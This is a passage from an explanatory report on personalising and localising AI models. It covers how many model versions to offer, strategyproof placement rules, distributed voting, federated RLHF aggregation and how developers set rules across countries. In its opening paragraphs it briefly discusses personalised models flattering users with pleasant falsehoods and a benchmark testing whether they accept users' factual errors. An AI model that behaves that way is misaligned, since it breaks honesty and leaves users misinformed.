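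Flattery also affects how we should read the gains in this section. If we measure welfare by how much people value the answers they receive, a pleasant falsehood counts as an improvement. A win rate of 67% doesn't measure whether the personalised answers left people better informed.

### Common facts and privacy

People could also end up with different accounts of the same events. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants rated how closely political explanations reflected their views. Using a participant's conversations raised the rating by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred her politics. An explanation can favour one side without containing a false statement, so these ratings don't show that participants came to believe different facts. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this more serious failure by checking whether a personalised model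 accepts a user's factual errors.

A developer can reduce this risk by personalising a model's style but not the facts it states. In the experiment with 28 volunteers, the scoring functions came from simulated preferences about traits such as length and formality, so at least some of the benefit is available without telling people what they want to hear. Style and substance are harder to separate on moral and religious questions, where much of the disagreement between users is about substance.

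Personalisation also requires a developer to hold information that users may not want it to have. The models in Jain and colleagues' study inferred political views from ordinary requests. Participants judged GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Participants could delete any messages they wanted to keep out of the study, but they removed only 14 of roughly 3,400. They may have been comfortable sharing the rest, or unaware of how much it revealed.

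GLHF needs only a list of groups, and the reward methods need only a few weights per person, so neither has to keep whole conversations after training. But even a short list is sensitive if it includes someone's religion. The most useful information for personalisation also reveals the most about what a person wants, because group labels unrelated to preferences bring no improvement in the worst case.

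A developer can still give up some accuracy for privacy. In the two-type example, suppose each user's device randomly reports the wrong type a quarter of the time. Nobody can then be sure of a user's type from her report, but the model still recovers half of the loss.

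## How many versions of a model should there be?

A developer can offer several fixed versions of a model and let people choose, instead of learning each person's tastes. More versions mean a closer fit, but someone has to tune, test and maintain each one. The best number depends on how the benefit of a closer fit compares with that extra work, and it rises with the number of users.

### The basic trade-off

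Suppose n users have ideals spread evenly along a line of length 1, where a position stands for how blunt someone wants the model to be. A user loses t dollars per unit of distance between her ideal and the version she uses, and each version costs F dollars. The developer does best to divide the line into v equal segments and put a version in the middle of each. The average user is then 1/(4v) from her version, so

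total cost = nt/(4v) + Fv

The total is lowest when one more version would cost exactly as much as it saves in misfit. This happens when the two terms are equal, at

v = √(nt/(4F))

and the cost per user is then √(tF/n). The table takes t = $10 and F = $100,000:

| Users | Best number of versions | Cost per user | Cost per user with one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
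| 1 million | 5 | $1.00 | $2.60 |
| 100 million | 50 | $0.10 | $2.50 |

A second version is worth its cost only when there are more than 80,000 users. As the population grows from one million users to 100 million, the best number of versions grows tenfold, so each version serves ten times as many people and still fits them ten times better. A single global model gains almost nothing from this growth, because nearly all of its cost is misfit. The developer doesn't need precise estimates of t and F, since offering twice or half the best number of versions raises the total cost by only 25%.

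The best number of versions is somewhat higher under max-min fairness. The worst-off users are at the edges of the segments, twice as far from a version as the average user. If everyone pays an equal share of the versions' cost, these users do best with about 1.4 times as many versions, or seven instead of five for a million users. That raises the average cost by about 6%, regardless of population size.

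Growth also helps small minorities. Suppose a group wants something that no existing version offers, and each member loses $5 as a result. A version for them pays for itself once the group has more than 20,000 members. A group that makes up 0.1% of users has 1,000 members in a population of a million, but 100,000 in a population of 100 million.

The best number of versions depends on what each one costs. If each needed its own $100 million training run, two would be best for 100 million users, and it would take a billion users to justify five.

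### More ways to disagree

People who agree about bluntness may disagree about religion or humour. To space versions a tenth of a unit apart across a range of one unit, a developer needs about 10 versions in one dimension, 100 in two and a million in six. With d dimensions of disagreement and v versions, misfit therefore shrinks only in proportion to v^(−1/d). For n users, the number of versions that best balances misfit against the cost of versions grows as n^(d/(d+1)), and the cost per user falls as n^(−1/(d+1)).

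If the population grows a hundredfold, and is already large enough to justify many versions, the results are:

| Dimensions of disagreement | Versions needed | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 10% of what it was |
| 2 | 22 times as many | 22% |
| 6 | 52 times as many | 52% |

The last row may be the most realistic for individual tastes, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that about six shared functions captured most of what their personalisation method could learn.

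The calculation so far assumes that new users have the same range of views as existing users. In *The Economics of Political Borders*, Spolaore (2012) argues that adding diverse regions to a country tends to make it more heterogeneous, whatever its starting point. If new users similarly stretch the line of views from length 1 to length r, the cost per user becomes √(trF/n). With 100 million users, doubling the range raises the best number of versions from 50 to 71 and the cost per user from 10 cents to 14.

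The cost per user stops falling only if the range grows as fast as the population. If the range were 100 times as wide, 100 million users would need 500 versions, and the cost per user would again be $1, the same as with a million users. Judging by the five-country survey, the range is unlikely to grow that fast for everyday requests, though such growth is more plausible for religion or sexual morality.

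### The same problem for nations

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) analyzes this trade-off for countries. A big country spreads the cost of its courts and army over more taxpayers, but more of them live under laws they dislike. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) presents a version of the model with people spread evenly along a line. When trade is completely open, its formula for the efficient number of countries is the same as the one above, with a government's fixed cost in place of F.

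Trade barriers favour larger countries because they leave companies in small countries with a smaller market. Sharing a base model and training data between versions of a model is roughly like open trade, because a version then loses less by having few users.

Alesina and Spolaore also concluded that there will generally be too many countries. Spolaore explained why in a 2012 paper, using an example with three regions of equal population. Suppose a separate government costs each resident $3, while a shared one costs $1. A union would adopt the policies of the Centre, whose preferences lie between those of the North and South. Each resident of the North and South dislikes these policies as much as losing $2.50. For every three people, one from each region, the union saves $6 and does $5 of harm, so it is worth having. But people in the North and South each save only $2, which is less than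 the $2.50 they lose, so two-thirds of the population votes to break it up.

The union could survive if each person in the Centre paid $1.50, split between one person in the North and one in the South, since all three would then be better off together than apart. But Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, notes that such payments seem rare. They can be costly to arrange or hard to promise credibly, and they may send money from poor regions to rich ones. They also give people a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike the shared policy.

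A single developer that pays for every version can weigh all these costs. The voting problem matters more when groups can adapt a downloadable model at their own expense, because they have no reason to consider what other users lose when fewer people share the cost of the common version.

Whether this produces too many versions depends on how misfit grows with distance. Reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, the economist David Friedman pointed out that their result assumes each unit of distance adds the same loss. If losses rise more steeply, a small group at the edge can suffer badly without having the votes to leave, and there may be too few countries. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, found that countries can also be too large when each one chooses how much to spend on public services and private spending is a poor substitute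 for them.

Berg and Kim (2016), in *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that larger countries provide better public services. Each person who moves to the larger country then makes it more attractive to the next, which can make the border unstable. This happens more easily when people have similar preferences, because those who move give up less. The same could happen to versions of a model if each one improves as it gets more feedback. Users might move to the most popular version even though a second one would serve many of them better.

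Friedman also doubted the evidence that larger countries provide public services more cheaply. It showed a statistically significant lower cost per person in larger countries for schooling, where savings from size are implausible, but not for defence, where they are plausible. Savings from sharing can be small for AI too. Longpre and colleagues estimated that training one model to cover many languages takes only slightly less computing than training several separate models. Sharing saves much more when the versions differ only in tone or values, since they can use the same knowledge.

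### Placing versions when people can lie

To place the versions well, the developer has to know what people want. If preferences lie on a line and there is one version, placing it at the median reported preference minimises total distance and is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by lying. With two versions, minimising total distance gives people a reason to lie, because a false report can draw in a version that would otherwise have served somebody else.

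Ma and Peng use a population of this kind in a proof. Suppose 100 people want a setting of 0, 50 want 0.5 and 100 want 1, on a scale with no limits. The best places for two versions are 0 and 1, which leave only the middle group dissatisfied, for a total distance of 25. Then one member of the middle group falsely reports that she wants −100. With no version near −100, her report would add about 100 to the total reported distance, so the rule puts one version at −100 and the other at 0.5. She gets exactly the setting she wants, but the true total rises to 100 and nobody uses the version at −100.

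Limiting the scale reduces the harm but not the ratio. If the whole example, including the false report, has to fit on a line of length 1, the total still quadruples, but only from about 0.25 to 1.

Ignoring distant reports would discard some honest ones. If 999 people agree and one wants something else, two versions can satisfy everyone perfectly. The lowest possible total is then 0, so a rule guaranteed to stay within any fixed multiple of it must give the lone dissenter her own version.

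Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, studied deterministic rules, which don't use chance. They showed that with two versions on a line and at least five people, any such rule that is strategyproof and keeps the total distance within a bounded multiple of the lowest possible either has a dictator or puts the versions at the lowest and highest reports. Placing them at the extremes is strategyproof because a lie can only move a version away from the liar. But with n people, the total distance can be n − 2 times the lowest possible, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee.

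Suppose that of 1,000 people, one wants 0, one wants 1 and 998 want 0.5. A single version at the median gives a total distance of 1 between people and their nearest version. The best two versions reduce the total to 0.5, but two versions at the extremes raise it to 499. Even when people are evenly spread between 0 and 1, versions at the extremes leave them 1/4 from the nearest version on average, no better than one version in the middle.

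Fotakis and Tzamos proved that with three or more versions, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone's reports alike can keep the total within a set multiple of the lowest possible, even a multiple that depends on the number of people. This is true even with only one more person than there are versions. It is also true for two versions and three people when preferences form a star, with several scales branching from a shared centre.

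### How chance helps

For two versions, a random rule from 2010 called Proportional keeps the expected total to at most four times the lowest possible, however large the population. It draws one person at random and puts a version at her ideal. Then it draws a second person, with probability proportional to their distance from the first, and puts the other version at that person's ideal. In the example with 1,000 people, this almost always serves the 998 and one of the dissenters, so the expected total is about 0.502, just above the minimum of 0.5.

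Nobody improved on four until August 2026, when Ma and Peng lowered it to 11/3, or about 3.67. They combined Proportional with a new rule that draws a pair of people with a probability proportional to the distance between them. Both rules have a worst case of four, but for different kinds of population. Let h measure, from 0 to 1, how far people are from the best two versions relative to the gap between those versions. Proportional's limit is 4 − h/2, and the new rule's is 3 + h. Using Proportional two-thirds of the time makes h cancel:

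(2/3)(4 − h/2) + (1/3)(3 + h) = 11/3

The combined rule is strategyproof when distance is measured in a straight line across any number of scales, and in some other spaces too.

Ma and Peng also proved that in large populations, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a total below about 1.21 times the lowest possible. They compare a population like the one with 250 people above with another in which someone actually wants the distant setting. Under a strategyproof rule, the middle group can't gain by lying, so the rule must miss the best placement in at least one of the two cases. The best possible guarantee for two versions in a large population is therefore between about 1.21 and 3.67 times the lowest total.

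Much less is known about serving users with more than two versions. For three versions on a line, the random rule that Fotakis and Tzamos describe has a limit of n − 1. Ma and Peng leave open whether their new rule can be extended beyond two versions.

A developer could instead make each person use the version closest to the ideal she reported. The liar in the earlier example would then be stuck with the version at −100. Fotakis and Tzamos had shown that with this restriction, Proportional is strategyproof for any number of versions and keeps the total distance within 4v times the lowest possible. They also describe a method by Nissim and colleagues that gets within roughly n^(−1/3) of the lowest average distance. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 for a million people and 0.001 for a billion, so the extra average distance accepted to keep people honest shrinks as the population grows. But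 people can't switch versions if the developer assigns them badly or their tastes change.

If people's preferences lie on a single line, the developer can let them switch versions without giving them a reason to lie, but it has to give up the worst-case guarantee. It could put five versions at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the reported preferences. Each version is then placed at a report of fixed rank, as with the median, so a lie can only move it further from the person who lied. This is also the best placement when users are evenly spread.

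Placing versions at percentiles also protects groups in proportion to their size. With v versions, any group with neighbouring ideals that makes up at least 1/v of the population gets a version within its range of views. With five versions the threshold is 20% of users, and with 50 it is 2%, so smaller minorities are protected as growth pays for more versions. A group below the threshold may get no version within its range. If 95% of people share one ideal and 5% share a higher one, all five versions match the majority's ideal, even though two versions would have been enough to satisfy everyone.

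### Could a few versions be enough?

The early versions bring most of the benefit. In the example with 100 million users, a single model costs $2.50 per user, and the cost is lowest with 50 versions, at 10 cents. Ten versions cost 26 cents per user, which achieves 93% of that reduction.

Fewer versions are needed if people hardly notice small differences. If a user's loss grows with the square of her distance from a version, but is still $10 across the whole line, the best number of versions is three for a million users and 12 for 100 million, instead of five and 50. People may also fall into a few distinct types. If there are four types, four versions satisfy everybody, and with 100 million users they cost a total of 0.4 cents per user.

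The five-country survey doesn't settle whether such types exist. Based on its cluster in the middle and its four corners, a developer could start with one moderate version and four others for everyday requests. But some of that pattern could be noise, so the developer would have to check whether people in the corners keep making the same choices.

A small set of shared versions can also compete with full personalisation. Suppose learning a user's tastes costs 50 cents in her time and computing, after which the model fits her perfectly. With one dimension of disagreement, personalisation is cheaper than the best set of shared versions below four million users and more expensive above that, because its cost per user stays the same as the population grows, while the cost per user of shared versions falls. With six dimensions, the cost of shared versions falls much more slowly, which favours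 personalisation. Users also need some time to find the shared version that suits them.

A few policies may be enough to serve people who disagree about what is fair. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of rules that runs from maximising total welfare to max-min fairness, with proportional fairness in between. It looks for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every rule in the family.

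The tests covered a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and real data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that decides which women in a maternal health programme get calls from health workers. The table shows the share of the best achievable score that each portfolio reached under the rule it served worst:

| Test | One policy | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
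|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 66% | 97% | 99% (10 policies) |
| Disaster aid | 71% | 94% | 100% (5 policies) |
| Health calls | 92% | 98% | 100% (7 policies) |

Kim and colleagues also proved that the portfolio never has to be larger than the order of

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where α is the share of the best score that it must reach, and κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of people or groups doesn't appear in this limit. But the limit stops being useful if a policy can leave somebody with almost nothing, because κ can then be enormous.

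Finding a portfolio takes more work than its size suggests. The largest required solving between 62 and 144 optimisation problems. A quicker method required only one per policy and, with portfolios of the same size, reached 92% for taxis and disaster aid and 99% for health calls.

A portfolio is a short list from which decision-makers choose one policy for everybody, not a set of versions for different users. None of the tests used a language model, but an AI developer could use a similar list to ask people to compare, say, seven working models instead of asking which mathematical definition of fairness they prefer.

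## What happens when countries or organisations aggregate first and combine later?

Suppose three countries with three users each choose between answers A and B. In each of the first two countries, two users prefer A and one prefers B. In the third, all three prefer B. If each country gets its own version of the model and chooses by majority vote, seven of the nine users get the answer they prefer. If all nine vote together on one model, B wins and suits five users. But if each country votes first and then casts a single vote for its winner, A wins by two countries to one and suits only four users.

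With national versions, each country makes its own decisions and nobody has to combine them. Federated training produces one shared model, so somebody has to decide how to combine what the groups report.

### When does a country need its own version?

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralisation theorem, which *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) reviews. Under the theorem, local public services that vary from place to place are better than uniform central ones if people want different things but live near others who want what they do. The theorem also assumes that one place's choice doesn't affect its neighbours and that central provision isn't cheaper.

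A global developer could achieve the same gain by adapting its own model to each country, since the gain comes from variety rather than local control. The last two assumptions are less likely to hold for AI. A version that discouraged vaccination could help a disease spread to other countries, and countries that build separate models lose the savings from sharing one.

How much national versions can improve the fit depends on how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Suppose each person has an ideal setting on a scale, and misfit is the squared distance between that ideal and the model's setting. The best single setting is the overall average, which leaves an average misfit equal to the total variance. The best national settings are the countries' averages, which leave only the variance within countries. If 10% of the total variance lies between countries, giving each country its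 best setting removes only 10% of the misfit. Adding users doesn't change that percentage unless the mix of views changes, and the five-country survey suggests that it is small for everyday requests.

A small average gain can matter a lot to one country. Suppose there are ten equally large countries with the same spread of opinion inside each, and the whole 10% gain comes from one country whose average opinion differs from that of the other nine. Giving that country its own version halves the misfit for people there and reduces it by about 1% in the others. Two versions achieve the full gain, and a developer who cared about the worst-off country would have a strong reason to offer both.

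### Who decides what a country wants?

These calculations set each version to its country's average preference, but a government that specifies the version may want a different setting. The residents' misfit is then the variance within the country plus the squared distance between the government's setting and their average. They gain from the national version only if the government's setting is closer to their average than the global model's is.

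If 10% of disagreement lies between countries, a typical country's average is about a third of a standard deviation from the global one. If a government misses its residents' average by more than that, they would be better off with the global model. In the example with ten countries, the unusual country's government could miss by almost one standard deviation and still improve on the global model, while the other nine governments could miss by only about a tenth of one.

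The usual argument for local control, that local governments know what residents want better than a distant authority does, is less convincing when a developer has millions of comparisons from a country's users and its government has none. A government may also know what residents want and prefer that they read something different. Letting people use any country's version would give them some protection against this and help minorities whose views are more common abroad.

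### How much support can a combined answer have?

When countries vote first and then combine their winners, an answer needs a bare majority of people in a bare majority of countries. If there are G equally large countries with p people each, and both numbers are odd, the smallest share of people who can get their way is

(G + 1)(p + 1) / (4Gp)

If each country decides by majority and a majority of countries then decides the outcome, the smallest share of people who can win is 44% for three countries of three people, 36% for five countries of five, and 25.3% for 101 countries of 1,001. This share falls as the number of countries and their populations grow, but never below a quarter.

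Real votes are usually much less extreme. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, cite the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won with 46.1% of the popular vote against Hillary Clinton's 48.2%.

If everyone cares equally, the winner with a quarter of the support has a welfare of 0.25 when the other answer would have given 0.75. That is a distortion of 3, and it arises even though everyone knows exactly how much each person values each answer. With more than two answers, the distortion can be much larger. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues assume that each person's values add up to 1, that the countries are equally large, and that each one backs the answer with the highest welfare among its own residents. The worst-case distortion is then

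1 + mG/2

Suppose ten countries are choosing among ten answers. People in the first country value every answer at about 0.1. Everyone in the second values answer b at 1. In each of the other eight, people value a local favourite at just over 0.5 and b at just under 0.5. Each country backs a different answer. If the tie-break picks the first country's choice, average welfare is about 0.01, whereas b would have given 0.51, or about 51 times as much. If each country instead picks the answer that most residents rank first, the limit on this ratio rises from 51 to 751.

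Neither limit depends on the total population when countries are equally large. When their sizes differ and each has one vote, the limit also depends on the ratio of the total population to that of the smallest country, so growth in other countries makes the limit worse.

Redrawing the groups may not help, since Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found cases in which no division into equal groups makes the best answer win. But the loss disappears if each country reports the total value its residents place on each answer, because adding up those totals gives the same result as adding up everyone's values. Countries would then have a reason to exaggerate, as individuals do.

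### Why distances limit the damage

The loss no longer grows with the number of countries if preferences behave like distances, as they do on the bluntness scale. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, proved that when the distances are known, choosing in two stages at most triples the average distance between people and the answer.

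Let D be people's average distance from the best answer. Each country picks the answer closest to its own residents, so people are on average at most D from their country's choice. Adding these two distances shows that the countries' choices are on average at most 2D from the best answer. The final winner is at least as close to the countries' choices as the best answer is, so it is also at most 2D from them on average. People are therefore on average at most D + 2D = 3D from the final winner.

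The two results differ because of indifferent people. In the ten-country example, the first country's residents decided the outcome even though they hardly cared about it. When the answers lie on a scale, someone who is indifferent between two of them is halfway between them, and so some distance from both. The better answer therefore can't be nearly perfect for everyone while the winner is terrible.

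If people only rank the answers, the limits are higher. Abam, Kareshki and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting*, give the latest figures:

| Where the method uses chance | Limit on average distance | Limit on the worst-served group's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Between 7 and 11 times the minimum | 5 times |
| Only when combining groups | 5 − 2/G times | 5 times |
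| At both stages | Just under 3 times | 3 times |

The method in the last row draws one person at random from each group, then draws one of those people and uses her favourite answer. If the groups are equally large, this is the same as drawing a random person from the whole population, so grouping does not worsen the result, and nobody gains by lying. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) studied methods that use chance when values add up to 1. According to Abam and colleagues' summary, using chance at both stages reduces the worst case to roughly √m, however many groups there are. If only the final stage uses chance, the worst case still grows in proportion to Gm².

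Groups can even improve the result when their members combine how strongly they feel before reporting a shared preference. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), groups of three or four people are enough to bring distortion below 3, the lowest level that any rule using individual rankings without randomness can guarantee. Distortion approaches 1 as the groups get larger. Countries are less suitable than mixed groups, because a country's residents can agree on something the rest of the world dislikes.

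### Can grouped voters be honest?

On a single scale, each country can report its median and the developer can use the median of those medians. As with an ordinary median, nobody can gain by lying. By the argument above, the total distance is at most three times the minimum.

*Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies the choice of two settings on a line when everybody has to live with both, as employees might with one model for drafting and another for checking. Each group puts forward one member's preferred setting, and the rule picks two of these. If people care about their total distance from the two settings, the best deterministic strategyproof rule keeps the cost within 2.41 times the minimum. No two-stage rule of this kind can guarantee better even if everyone is honest, so removing the incentive to lie does not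 make the worst case worse. If people care only about the setting that is further away, the limit is 4.5 with strategyproofness and 4 without it. None of these limits depends on the number of people or groups.

### Training one model on many countries' scores

In federated versions of RLHF, groups can report scores instead of winners. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in a set of Pew opinion polls as one group. A central server puts survey questions to the shared model and sends the model's answers to every group. Each group scores the answers with a small model that predicts its members' opinions, and returns only the scores. The server combines the scores into one reward and uses it to update the shared model.

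Srewa and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-2b-it to compare four ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that scored low in the past. Most differences were small. In one test of how well the model predicted the spread of opinion, the average error was 0.05 and the worst-served country's error was 0.06 under the average, lowest-score and adaptive rules.

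The gaps were larger when the model had to rank the possible answers in each country's order of preference. In the version with the highest scores, the adaptive rule averaged 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the plain average and 0.53 for the lowest-score rule. But the worst-served country did slightly better under the plain average, at 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst-served country's score under the adaptive rule, which seems to be a mistake, since the results table lists it as the average. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these polls may contain less conflict between groups than other data.

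The same team refined the adaptive rule in *APPA*, published in April 2026, and tested it on three small models. One dataset again covered countries, and the other covered demographic groups in the United States. The table shows the results for ranking answers by country, with the average across countries first and the worst-served country second:

| Model | Before any training | Average rule | Lowest-score rule | Adaptive rule |
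|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

With Gemma, the adaptive rule scored 0.461 for the worst-served country. That is 28% higher than the average rule's 0.359, which is the headline result, but only 6% higher than the original model's 0.434. A first round of training, on the most common answer to each question, had lowered the original model's score to 0.329, and the average rule recovered only part of that loss.

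Focusing on the lowest score had its clearest drawback with Llama. Compared with the average rule, it raised the worst-served country's score by 3% but lowered the average score by 14%. The adaptive rule improved both, so the loss again came largely from imperfect training.

The adaptive rule's advantage in ranking was smaller for the American groups. It raised the worst-served group's score by 2% to 10% over the average rule, and with Gemma the average score fell by 3%. With Llama and Qwen, the lowest-score rule protected the worst-served group better. Differences between the rules were also generally smaller when models predicted the spread of opinion instead of ranking answers.

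All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the "opinions" the models had to match were predictions. The tests also weighted every group equally, so the reported averages are over countries or demographic groups rather than people.

### When would a group rather train alone?

A group that a shared model serves poorly may leave. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, studied this for groups that each want to estimate a quantity, such as their members' average preference. A group with little data has a noisy estimate. Sharing reduces the noise but pulls the estimate towards what other groups want.

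In their example, the noise in each sample has a variance of 10, and the groups' true averages have a variance of 1. A group's expected squared error is 10 divided by its number of samples if it trains alone. The table compares this with one shared model that weights groups by their data:

| Samples in each of three groups | Error alone | Error in one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
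| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |

When groups have equal amounts of data, they all gain from sharing a model until the number of samples per group reaches the noise divided by the variance between groups, which is ten here. After that, every group does better with its own model. Growth therefore weakens the case for a shared model. In this example, when each group has five times as much data, sharing goes from cutting the error by a third to doubling it.

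For preferences, a country could reach the turning point, where it does better alone, with very few people. If 10% of disagreement lies between countries and each person gives one rating, the noise is nine times the variance between countries. A country estimating a single average would then need only nine randomly chosen people before it did better alone. In Donahue and Kleinberg's results for linear regression, the noise is multiplied by the number of features, so a model with 50 features would need about 450 people. A country with thousands of raters would therefore have little statistical reason to share preference data, though it could still gain from sharing text and computing.

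In the last row of the table, the large group leaves because its error is slightly lower alone. The two small groups then share a model with an error of 1.5, so they gain too. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) proved that a group training alone wants to join others exactly when doing so would lower the total error, with each group weighted by its data. Groups can still settle into a poor arrangement, but its total error is never more than nine times the lowest possible.

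The option to leave limits how much a shared model can favour small groups. With the same noise and disagreement as before, a group with six samples has an error of 1.67 when it trains alone, and a group with 20 has an error of 0.5. If they share a model and weight it by their data, the large group has 77% of the weight and the errors fall to 1.57 and 0.49. Max-min fairness would weight the groups equally, which makes both errors 1.04. But the large group will leave if its weight falls below 76%, because it would then do better alone. At 76%, the small group's error is still 1.54, so voluntary sharing can give it only about 20% of the improvement over training alone that max-min fairness would.

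The option to leave also protects small groups. In *Fairness in model-sharing games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) studied shared models that weight each group by how much data it has. They proved that if no group would do better alone, a small group's error is at most a large group's error multiplied by the ratio of their sample sizes. With six and 20 samples, the ratio is 3.3 and the small group's error is 3.2 times the large group's. With six and 40 samples, it would be 6.9 times as large, above the ratio of 6.7, and both groups would rather train alone.

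Personalisation makes sharing easier to sustain. If each group can choose how much weight to give every other group's estimate, including none, no group can lose by taking part. But a large group may gain very little. In an example with three groups of 30 samples each and one of 300, weighting estimates this way lowers the small groups' error from 0.333 to 0.269 and the large group's from 0.0333 to 0.0325. Each group also ends up with a different model.

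Donahue and Kleinberg's examples count only errors and leave out the cost of training a separate model. A country that leaves a shared language model has to pay for its own, so it may accept a worse fit to avoid the expense. In the example with six and 20 samples, the large group would accept equal weights if it considered the cost of training its own model as bad as an extra error of 0.54. A fixed training cost is smaller per user in a larger country, so the countries with the most users can most easily threaten to leave.

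## Which arrangements have AI companies and governments chosen?

Few countries can build a leading AI model, so most governments that want a national version have to adapt somebody else's. OpenAI's localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), starts from this fact. OpenAI keeps one set of rules for all countries and lets governments, businesses and individual users adjust the model's behaviour within those rules.

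### One rulebook with adjustable defaults

OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, a public document that it trains its models to follow. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides them into hard rules, which neither users nor businesses can override, and defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override a default by asking the model to insult him for fun. The model can adjust its tone and length to the context of a conversation, but it departs from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if a user or business explicitly asks.

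OpenAI lets users adjust its defaults, so it doesn't have to settle most disagreements about style for the whole population. Someone who wants blunt advice, for example, can ask for it. People still disagree about the hard rules, and the defaults still don't suit everyone who leaves them unchanged.

Writing the rules takes about as much work for a million users as for a billion. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the company's rules, which it publishes as one document for everybody. Getting a model to follow the rules is harder in a large population, because some situations arise only when there are many users. A failure that happens once in 100 million conversations will probably never appear in testing, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

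OpenAI also sets some rules for particular groups of users. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons and less on detailed rules, but has a similar structure. A few prohibitions are absolute, businesses can change many defaults, and users can make further changes within the limits a business sets. By default, Claude generally doesn't volunteer opinions on divisive political questions. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app also favour a balance of viewpoints on such questions unless the user asks for a particular one.

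In China, the state sets part of the fixed core. A 2023 regulation requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer can't let users in China adjust its system's position on the Communist Party.

### What localisation may change

OpenAI allows a country's local version of its models to use the country's language and accents, follow its laws and reflect its cultural norms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment, including those for governments. These prohibit using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life.

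OpenAI makes further promises about its consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localisation can change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out of an answer, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it has added.

These promises can conflict. If a country bans the promotion of gay rights, an answer that leaves out the arguments in favour is not balanced, even with a notice attached. But users can learn from the notice that they should look elsewhere, which is much better than giving them an answer that appears complete.

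Applying each law only in its own country also limits how much restrictions add up as a service expands. Suppose ten countries each ban a different topic, and each topic makes up 1% of requests everywhere. A global model that obeyed all ten laws would refuse 10% of requests, and an eleventh country could raise that to 11%. With regional restrictions, the model would refuse 1% of requests in each country, however many countries joined. OpenAI still has to study each new country's law and test that the model follows it, so this work grows with the number of countries.

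It's less clear how much protection users have when the customer is a government. The promises about balance and disclosure cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models explicitly change the model's point of view. A ministry that runs its own version might be able to do the same if it stays within the red lines.

### Asking the public

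For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to prompts where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Three answers reflected different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A separate model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

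That average could mean that everyone agrees with the Spec on four questions in five, or that a fifth of people disagree with it about everything. The second case would be a much bigger problem for max-min fairness. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

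A random sample of 1,000 people would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, but OpenAI's sample wasn't random. Every participant had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. That leaves an average of 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the survey can't show much about how countries differ.

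OpenAI concentrated on widely shared preferences, and its staff decided which ones to adopt. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI accepted a change about political content for broad audiences but rejected proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to individuals. Participants had judged each answer separately, without considering risks such as mass political persuasion, so OpenAI had a reason not to follow them automatically. But it didn't ask them whether the final changes matched what they meant. The company says future work could produce several sets of defaults for people with different values.

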